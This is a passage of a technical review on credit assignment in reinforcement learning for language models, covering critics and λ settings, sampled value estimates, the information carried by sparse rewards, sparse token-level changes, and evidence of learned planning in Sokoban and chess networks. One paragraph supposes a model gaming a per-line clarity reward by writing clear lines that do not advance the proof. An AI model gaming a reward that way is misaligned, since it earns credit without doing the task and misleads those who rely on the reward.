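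With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 41.3 per cent when the policy's λ was 0.95 and 41.9 at 0.99, but only 29.4 at 1. Setting the policy's λ to 1 credits every token with the real outcome instead of relying on the critic's later estimates. This removes the bias, but the extra noise evidently reduced accuracy more than the bias did. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any critic can be used in the policy's credit without adding bias, but their derivation shows this only for the estimate subtracted at the step itself. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic's estimates for later steps still affect the update.

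Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both corrections and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

For an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, so credit draws mainly on the next 500 tokens instead of the next 20. The final reward has a direct weight of 37 per cent 500 tokens from the end, but only about two billionths at the first token. Credit for the opening of a long answer therefore still reflects the outcome mainly through the critic.

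The full method scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without λ adjusted to length | 45 |
| DAPO, a GRPO variant with no critic | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

A good critic can evidently pass information about an outcome back over thousands of tokens, but training with a bad critic works much worse than training without one. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that critics themselves help, because *VAPO* also adds a term that trains the model to imitate correct answers, and it scored 54 without that term.

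### Where the forecast is stored

A critic forecasts the outcome, but it is usually a separate network that a developer can discard after training, because the model generates text without it. The policy may have learned to write B after "red" because training used the critic's forecasts to credit B there, without the policy containing any forecast of its own. Successful training with a critic is therefore no evidence for the third claim, that the policy represents the outcome and uses it to choose what to write.

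If the policy and the critic share layers, training the critic also shapes the hidden states that the policy uses, and pushes them to carry information about the outcome at every position. Schulman and colleagues suggested sharing layers as future work, hoping that useful features would speed up learning. Sharing would give the policy access to a forecast of the outcome, though its choice of tokens might not depend on that forecast.

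GRPO has no critic. Its only estimate of the outcome is the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, which it calculates after the answers are complete. It doesn't estimate how well an answer is going partway through. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, methods without critics dominate the training of language models, and few methods assign credit using learned estimates.

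The network may still develop a forecast of the outcome for its own use. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small readouts to predict success from a model's hidden states. Before the model wrote anything, fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in a hidden state were enough to predict moderately well whether its answer would be right. That prediction could reflect only how hard the question looks. But they also found a small set of numbers that peak at a key insight and dip at a logical error during the answer.

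When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of the success-predicting numbers in one early layer to zero, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent. Removing the same share at random did not lower accuracy, and factual recall changed little. They call this evidence preliminary because the selected numbers may overlap with ones that are unusually large and important for other reasons. The positions of the selected numbers also overlapped more than expected by chance between two models trained from the same base model with separate reinforcement learning. This overlap is consistent with a forecast of success that was either inherited from pretraining or built by reward.

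### Finer credit than one number per answer

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on dividing an outcome reward among steps, 56 of which propose methods. Giving every step equal credit works tolerably for short answers, but an agent may take dozens of turns and write over 100,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at the third turn makes the task fail, every correct action after it receives the same penalty as the mistake.

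The most direct remedy is to estimate V by sampling. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer into reasoning steps. At each boundary between steps, it has the model complete the answer nine times from the text so far and uses the fraction of correct answers as V. Every token in a step gets credit equal to the change in V across that step.

They used the same approach, with 256 continuations, to test PPO's critic. The critic looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, but for most of training it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors were also larger later in the answer, perhaps because it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed. Most steps had almost no advantage, so under uniform credit most updates go to steps that made little difference.

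VinePPO, which replaces PPO's critic with sampled values, was more accurate than PPO on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, for models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It also beat GRPO and filtered imitation. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third and two thirds of the time, respectively. At the same accuracy on training problems, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO on new problems. Since the two methods differ only in how they estimate values, these results are good evidence that better credit assignment caused the gain.

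VinePPO also settles much of the argument about local credit. It computes a step's credit using only the values just before and just after that step, as at λ = 0, so a good step can receive positive credit in an answer that ends up wrong. Both values are still averages of real outcomes. This finer credit strengthens the link between a step and the outcome because it removes the noise from other steps without changing the average gradient.

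Methods that use less compute replace the outcome with something easier to measure, which can weaken the link between credit and the outcome. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, which gives every token in a response equal credit. Its method blanks out each token in turn and measures how much the model's probabilities for its final answer change. Influential tokens then get a larger share of the credit, while the total stays the same. A faster version estimates the influence from gradients.

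| Credit | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Weighted by the model's uncertainty at each token | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| Weighted by influence, gradient version | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| Weighted by influence, blanking version | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Random weights failed, which shows that uneven credit alone does not help. In a separate check, Li and colleagues replaced tokens in correct answers with the model's second choice and let the model continue from there. The influence scores were better than uncertainty at finding the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong.

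However, a token's influence on the answer is different from its influence on whether the answer is right. In "3 + 2 + 1 = 6", blanking out "2" would probably change the model's answer a lot. If the final answer to the whole problem is wrong, the method might therefore punish this correct token more than uniform credit does, because the final result still decides whether the credit is positive or negative. The reweighted update is also no longer guaranteed to follow the gradient of expected reward, even with unlimited samples. The gains of about two points suggest that the better focus outweighs these drawbacks on the problems tested.

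Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, avoid extra sampling in another way. After each segment of reasoning, they measure the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution, and credit the segment with the increase. This rewards progress towards a known solution, so a segment that begins a valid but unfamiliar proof could lose credit by making the reference proof less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could become nonsensical if a problem has several very different good solutions, though they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

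Zhang therefore treats critics, judges and similar scores as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations. This check can be hard for agents, because feeding a transcript back into a model does not restore the website or database that the agent had changed. Zhang constructs a case in which an agent's action always matches a hidden condition and the reward is always 1. The records are equally consistent with action 1 being better or worse on average than action 0, so no critic trained only on them could work out which action deserves the credit.

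## How much a single sparse reward can teach each step

Finer credit helps a model make better use of a reward, but a reward of 1 or 0 holds very little information to begin with. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A single success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode, and it carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. GRPO, which trains on groups of answers, adds a further limit. It gives every answer zero credit if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the model learns from a group only if it contains both a success and a failure.

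| Success rate | Bits per episode | Chance that a group of 16 teaches anything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |

The averages combine outcomes that carry very different amounts of information. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a failure carries about 0.001 bits because it was nearly certain, while a success carries about 10 bits because only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. GRPO also gives a rare success more weight than a failure. With one success in a group of 16, the success gets a credit of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26.

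Likelihood training supplies far more information than a single end-of-episode reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token of text can carry up to 15.6 bits, though a good model already predicts most tokens well and learns less from them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares the two methods and counts the bits in reinforcement learning runs. The company's run on competition mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, so the rewards supplied less than a megabyte.

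### Credit for steps that did not matter

Under uniform credit, that one bit multiplies the update to every token, including tokens that had no effect on the result. Suppose the model in the A/B example then writes 999 filler words that never affect success, choosing "so" or "thus" with equal probability each time. With the average return of 0.2 as the baseline, writing "so" in a successful episode raises the logit of "so" by 0.4, and writing "thus" lowers it by 0.4. In a failed episode, the changes are 0.1 in the opposite directions. Over many episodes these changes cancel, because episodes succeed equally often whichever word the model writes.

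The filler words' effects on the update don't cancel in any single episode. Each filler word adds a variance of 0.04, nearly as much as the 0.048 from the choice between A and B. If one parameter affects all thousand choices equally, the variances add up to about 40, while the useful push stays at −0.08. To bring the typical error down to the size of the useful push, we would need to average over about 8 episodes without the filler and about 6,250 with it.

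In this example the noise variance grows in proportion to length, but it can grow faster. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, writes the variance of the whole update as

Var(R Σₜ Sₜ) = Σₜ Var(R Sₜ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(R Sᵢ, R Sⱼ)

where Sₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t. A response of T tokens has T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms, so in the worst case the noise grows with the square of the length. The covariances are zero for filler, because the words are independent of each other and of the reward. They can be large when the result depends on combinations of tokens, as it does in a long proof.

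Agents make the problem worse, since they may write hundreds of words of reasoning for each short action. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that actions made up about 4 per cent of the tokens that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote while playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They measured how uncertain a frozen copy of the model was at each token. Average uncertainty over the action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle, while uncertainty over the reasoning tokens had almost no correlation with it.

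He and colleagues then reduced the weight of the reasoning tokens in the update and increased the weight of the more uncertain action tokens. With PPO, the success rate on Sokoban rose from 26.2 to 37.5 per cent. On Sudoku, a model with half a billion parameters went from 16.2 to 81.4 per cent. These gains are good evidence that giving every token equal credit wastes much of the signal, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is unimportant. The action depends on the reasoning before it, and an average over nearly 200 reasoning tokens could hide a few that decide the outcome.

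### Two opposite conclusions

One argument for expecting foresight is that the reward is sparse. If a grader rewarded every line of a proof for being clear, a model could earn reward by writing clear lines that didn't help prove the theorem. With an outcome reward, training on average makes a line more likely only if it improves the outcome. On this argument, the sparser the reward, the more completely training selects each step for its consequences.

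The opposite argument is that a single reward carries too little information to build new forward-looking computation, and mostly adjusts what the model learned in pretraining. *bits per sample* points out that each sample in reinforcement learning takes far more computation than in pretraining and, for most of training, supplies far less information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses rough figures to estimate that GPT-4 had room to store about 3 bits for every token of its pretraining text.

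*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the arithmetic but notes that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within ten updates, which pretraining could never do. It argues that nearly all the bits in pretraining are about things irrelevant to the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while the single bit in a reward is only about success. A few such bits can move a strong model a short way in the right direction. The essay agrees that so few bits could not teach a model language from scratch, and it calls its account speculative.

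The two arguments are compatible because the instrumental argument is about what the reward selects for, while the counting argument is about how much it can specify. Picking one of a thousand habits that a model already has takes only 10 bits, but specifying a new circuit with a million parameters could take millions. A sparse reward can still teach new computation if there are enough episodes. As the essay notes, AlphaZero and the early Atari agents learned from scratch by reinforcement, though the Atari agents needed enormous amounts of play. For language models, then, how much a sparse reward can teach depends largely on how far the desired behaviour is from what the starting model already does.

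### How far an outcome reward can go beyond the starting model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the amount of training needed depends on that distance in a simplified model. Each prompt has exactly one right response, N tokens long, with k options for every token. The reward is 1 only if the whole response is right. The model computes fixed features of the text, and training adjusts only a final layer that turns these features into probabilities.

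If the starting model writes the right response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can make that response nearly certain after a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α. A starting probability of 1 per cent is therefore not a serious problem. But a model that guesses uniformly among k options at each of N tokens has a probability of only 1/kᴺ, which is less than one in 10¹⁹² for 32 options and 128 tokens.

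Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier and prove that, in the worst case, no other method that uses only outcome rewards can overcome it. Better pretraining could help the model do better than guessing on the hardest prompts, but in the worst case, the data required would also be enough for ordinary likelihood training to solve them.

With a process reward, a checker reports after every token whether the response is right so far. The model can find the right first token in about k tries, keep it and move on to the second, so the number of checks grows with N × k instead of kᴺ. In the same example, N × k is 4,096.

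They also ran an experiment of this size, starting with a model that gave the right response a probability below 10⁻¹² for 4 of the 32 kinds of prompt. After 4,000 updates with an outcome reward, all four were still at zero, while process rewards raised their average. Prompts with a higher starting probability improved under the outcome reward too.

The proof supports the counting argument, but it assumes harder conditions than real tasks present. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and a program that checks only the final answer accepts all of them. Training on easier problems can also help a model learn harder ones, as it did in the artificial language where GRPO eventually solved problems that the starting model had failed in 1,024 attempts. The proof also keeps the features fixed, so it doesn't show whether an outcome reward would change what a network computes in its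 hidden states.

Process rewards get past the barrier, but they weaken the instrumental argument. A checker that can approve the first token must already have information about how the right response begins. The checker then supplies the foresight, and the model can learn each token from an immediate reward, much as it would under MONA.

### Sparse reward before and after supervised training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the dependence on the starting model directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, about life being like a box of chocolates. Some models began from their usual weights, and others first had supervised training on text that included the quotation. The table gives the percentage of responses with the quotation before and after reinforcement learning with a sparse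 reward:

| Model | Usual weights: before | Usual weights: after | Supervised first: before | Supervised first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

Starting from its usual weights, the largest model never produced the quotation, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 updates and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. When Clay and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B partial reward for text close to the quotation, its success rate reached nearly 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

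They repeated the test on one AIME problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it 3.9 per cent of the time before training. Training with a sparse reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, or to 85.9 per cent if the model first had supervised training on the solution. A denser reward, in which another model gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2 per cent without the supervised training. The model achieved this partly by combining steps into valid solutions that differed from the one in the supervised data.

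These results show that learning from a sparse reward requires some successes, but they don't reveal a simple threshold. A starting success rate of 3.5 per cent was enough for Qwen2-7B to learn the quotation, but 3.9 per cent was not enough for steady progress on the AIME problem, even though nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain a success at that rate. The experiments also provide little evidence about foresight, since a model can recite a quotation or repeat a memorised answer without forecasting anything.

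Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about success. With prompts from a narrow set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still got better at mathematics. OLMo 3, trained similarly, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on GSM8K. They suggest that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already tends to write, which helps only if those tendencies are good. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that training selected steps for their effect on the outcome. Comparing the score with that of a model trained on random rewards would help to show whether it did.

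### Reinforcing a rare way of working

A sparse reward can greatly improve a model's performance if the model occasionally does the right thing. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* using the parity task, in which the model reads a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. A share p of the training texts show the running product after each number, and the rest give only the answer.

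Multiplying a running product by one more number is easy to learn, but finding the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard. Next-token training therefore teaches the model to solve the problem when it writes out its working and to guess when it answers directly. The model also learns to write out its working as often as the training text does, with probability p. If p is below one third, the most probable choice is to stop early, so a model that always picks its most probable token does no better than chance. With p at 25 per cent, this was still true after more than ten million training sequences.

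An outcome reward quickly makes written working more common. Written working always gives the right answer here, while guesses are right half the time, so each round of training on the correct answers doubles the odds of working in writing. In the A/B example, a round multiplied the odds of B by six. The share of responses with written working passes one third after one round if it starts at 25 per cent, and after six rounds if it starts at 1 per cent. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent after very little reinforcement learning, and the responses grew from one number to 50. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this training works efficiently unless written working is exponentially rare in the training text.

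They found the same pattern in five-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from near zero to 100 per cent. Reinforcement learning failed on seven-digit numbers when only a tenth of the training texts showed the working, because next-token training had not yet taught the model to do the working correctly. On the parity task, it could also fail if it started too early in pretraining, even though the responses grew longer.

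Parity supports both opposing arguments. Writing the first running product gets no reward by itself and becomes common only because it leads to the right answer. But the model had already learned every operation it uses from next-token training, and it only had to learn from the reward to keep going. A fixed habit of writing out the working is enough for that, without predicting the answer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar change across several model families, where reinforcement learning shifts how often a model uses each of its reasoning strategies. It also proves that this shift widens the range of problems a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts under some conditions and narrows it under others.

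### Where the trained model chooses differently

If a sparse reward mainly redirects a capable model, most of the model's token choices should stay the same. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. Each trained version's most likely token differed from its base model's at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At those positions, the trained version's most likely token was nearly always among the base model's top five, and usually ranked second or third.

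Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers inserted the trained model's choices into the base model's answers, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This match was guaranteed, because both models always wrote their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. Two other tests are more informative. Replacing the tokens with random alternatives did not help. Using the trained model's choice only where the base model was uncertain recovered the whole gain in one pair of models, almost all of it in another and part of it in the rest.

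*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, avoids the circularity by sampling tokens and swapping them only where the two models' probabilities differ substantially. It tested Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME, with two trained versions:

| Trained version | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
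| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few made a difference. Most of the base model's tokens that led the trained model to wrong answers looked sensible. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed its probabilities at many more positions, so further training doesn't always change so few.

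The policy gradient itself helps to explain where the changes fall. Suppose a model gives one token probability π and another 1 − π, and the first leads to an expected return higher by D. The average push on the first token's logit is

π(1 − π)D

At π = 0.5 this is 0.25D, but at π = 0.99 it is 0.0099D, about 25 times smaller. The push is large only when the model gives substantial probability to more than one option and the choice affects the outcome. Most tokens in a solution fail one of these conditions, because grammar or arithmetic already determines them or the alternatives work equally well.

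Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested the importance of positions where a model is undecided about the next token. They measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when it is sure of one. In Qwen3-8B's answers, half the tokens had almost no entropy. The highest-entropy tokens, which they call forking tokens, tended to be words that set the direction of the answer, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait".

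They then trained three base models with updates from only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy:

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, forking tokens | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, forking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse. Wang and colleagues think the forking tokens help because they keep the model exploring different approaches. Reinforcement learning also left most of the forks in place. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 per cent of the highest-entropy positions were the same before and after training.

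So a small number of changed tokens is weak evidence of little foresight. Two chess players may agree on most moves of a game and differ only on the few that decide it, and those few may take the most calculation. A model can also be uncertain about a token that doesn't affect the result, such as whether to write "so" or "thus". Reinforcement learning changes the most likely token at far fewer positions than the 20 per cent that Wang and colleagues count as forks, as we would expect if it acts mainly on the forks that affect the result. However, *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also overturned some choices the base model had been confident about.

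Rare changes at uncertain positions are not evidence that the model forecasts the outcome there. A habit of writing "wait" after a long calculation could raise accuracy by prompting a check, and it would produce the same pattern. Akgül and colleagues matched the performance of full reinforcement learning on mathematics using a few hundred answers from the base model. They made tokens from right answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely, only at uncertain positions. They present this method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, but it still selects tokens by outcome. Their result suggests that this selection needs very little data when the base model already produces good options.

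### Small changes to the parameters

The changes to the network can be small as well. Thinking Machines used LoRA, which freezes each matrix of parameters and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 did as well as training every parameter. Rank 1 gives an 8-billion-parameter model about 3 million trainable parameters, still roughly ten times the 320,000 bits that the rewards could supply. In larger runs, the LoRA models also learned to backtrack and check their work.

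Without such a restriction, reinforcement learning spreads its changes more widely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this training altered 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters, in nearly every matrix, and that the changes to most matrices were nearly full rank. The two results are consistent, because a simple change can be enough for a task even if ordinary training finds a more complicated one.

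If reward changes a model only slightly, it has probably connected a forecast the model already makes to a choice that did not previously depend on it, rather than built a large new planning system. In the A/B example with "red" and "blue" prompts, a network that already represents the colour may need only one new connection to output the right token.

Counts of changed tokens can also miss changes in the computation at other positions, because they are based only on next-token probabilities. Training can change the information a hidden state holds for later use without changing the next token. This can happen even when only forking tokens are used. Wang and colleagues removed the updates to the probabilities of the other 80 per cent, but the gradient from each fork still reaches the hidden states at those positions through attention, as it does from the final token when γ is 0.

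## Evidence from inside networks trained by reinforcement

Counts of changed tokens can miss changes in what a network computes, so some researchers examine hidden states directly. Their most detailed results come from small networks that play games. A game-playing agent can start from random parameters, so if it plans, it must have learned to plan from its training and not from human text.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

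*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure.

The network Bush and colleagues trained has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries information from one move to the next. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. After 250 million moves of training with a policy gradient and a critic, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels from the same set as its training levels.

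The agent earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every move. This is close to a pure outcome reward because, without discounting, the rewards for individual boxes add up to the number of boxes on targets at the end minus the number at the start. The discount factor was 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of 33 moves. A reward 50 moves away still counted for 22 per cent of its value.

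The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. They measured the probes by F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect probe. Averaged over the five possible answers, the scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes, depending on the layer.

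Probes given only the visible contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25, an easy baseline to beat because one square reveals little about the rest of the board. Probes given a three-by-three patch of the board scored 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores of the probes given the hidden states.

The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, partly from one move to the next and partly during the three runs before a single move. In some levels the network first represents a short route, then replaces it with a longer one when the short route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, the predictions became more accurate. Probes for facts such as "the action three moves from now" did only slightly better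 than probes on the visible board. The network therefore seems to store a map of routes rather than a list of future moves.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state, and at the start of the long route they added its vector for moving along that route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

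| Route edited | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, so some of the successes may come only from disturbing the short route. But the gap is still large, especially in the third layer. The agent's moves depend on what the network represents about later moves, which is much stronger evidence of planning than the probe scores alone.

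Another set of levels tests for short-sightedness. In each, a box sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns 1 immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels when it had to move at once, but it solved the vast majority after standing still for a few moves. The network needed more time to extend its plan back from the end of the corridor, and editing the plan to include a step into the corridor could work in place of that extra time. Discounting does not explain the failures, because a bonus of 10 is worth more than an immediate 1 unless it is over 75 moves away.

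So training with a policy gradient can produce forward-looking computation that later choices depend on, even without any text to imitate. But the same agent acts greedily when it has too little time to compute. Training gave it a way to look ahead but did not ensure that it used this ability fully on every move.

The architecture may have helped, because repeating the same layers before each move suits a plan that grows bit by bit, and a grid of hidden states suits a game in which each square mostly affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues tested a version with nine layers that run only once per move. It solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, and its hidden states also contained plans that the researchers could edit, though the network needed more moves to form them. They also found preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more standard design with no memory between moves. Planning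 therefore does not require repeating layers within a move, but all of these networks keep a grid that matches the board.

In a simplified Pac-Man game, the evidence was weaker. Probes found little trace of the agent's route over the whole game but did better on the next 16 moves. The agent seemed to plan as far as a nearby pill or ghost. This may be because the ghosts move, so long plans soon go out of date.

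### How the plan grows

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same design for 2 billion moves, also with γ = 0.97. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box pushes 50 moves in advance. On difficult standard levels, editing the plan sent a box in the direction the researchers chose 49.3 per cent of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5 per cent of the time. Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into an obvious trap.

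Plans of that length are surprising because distant rewards had little direct effect on a move's credit. The algorithm processed experience in stretches of 20 moves, so a reward more than 20 moves later could affect a move's credit only through the critic's estimates. With λ at 0.5, even a reward ten moves later had a direct weight of less than 1 per cent. Most of the information about distant rewards must have come through the critic's estimates.

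The way the network builds a plan helps explain how it can look further ahead than its direct rewards reach. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in the network's parameters. Each layer holds 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. Many channels each stand for one direction, and a high number at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. Some parameters extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so a different route can replace it. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

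A rule for adding one square can produce a route of any length if it runs enough times. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, counting the outer walls, but it solved a forty-by-forty level after the researchers strengthened the route-extending parameters by a factor of 1.4. So reward may only need to reach far enough to teach the rule.

The researchers also erased what selected channels carried over from the previous move, but let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. Four more networks, trained from other starting points, showed similar structures.

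It is less clear whether the agent chooses between plans by their outcomes. Bush and colleagues take the abandoned routes as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and for a comparison between values. They found neither, but they have low confidence in this negative result. The network could produce the same behaviour by pruning blocked routes and favouring the strongest one. The third claim is that a network represents the outcome and chooses by it. This network meets much of that claim because it represents a way to a solved board and acts on it, but it may not represent how good the solved board is.

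### Moves whose only benefit is more computation

The agent in the 2024 experiments sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box. Circling does not change the puzzle, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent circles because its network keeps improving the plan in the meantime.

Several tests support this. The plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per move while the agent circled, compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other games. Forcing the agent to stand still for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle moves, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained versions that were penalised less for waiting than for moving, and these often waited instead of circling.

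Circling is a good example of a step that training selects because of its effect on the outcome. Its immediate reward is negative, and its benefit depends entirely on what the network computes afterwards. Likelihood training on other players' games would teach a network to circle only if those players circled, no matter how much the extra time might help the network itself. But the network doesn't need to forecast that benefit in order to circle, since a habit of circling whenever its plan is incomplete would be enough.

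These results also affect the counting argument about sparse rewards. Bush and colleagues' 250 million moves make up between 2 and 7 million games, judging by the length limit and the trained agent's average game. Taufeeque and colleagues' network, which has the same design, has 1.29 million parameters. Reinforcement can evidently build a planner from scratch when there are several games for every parameter and some rewards arrive during the game. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used a similar number of episodes to train a far larger network, so the Sokoban results do not show that a language model would gain a new planner in the same way.

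### Look-ahead in a chess network

People often cite a chess network alongside the Sokoban agents, although it was trained quite differently. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search and examined only the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps a hidden state for each of the 64 squares.

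In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it represents the checkmate, its hidden state for h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its hidden state for a single square into the run on the original board. Over 22,500 puzzles, copying the tenth-layer state for the square of the third move had a large effect, which would typically cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Other squares had much smaller effects, apart from the square of the first move and the one the researchers had altered.

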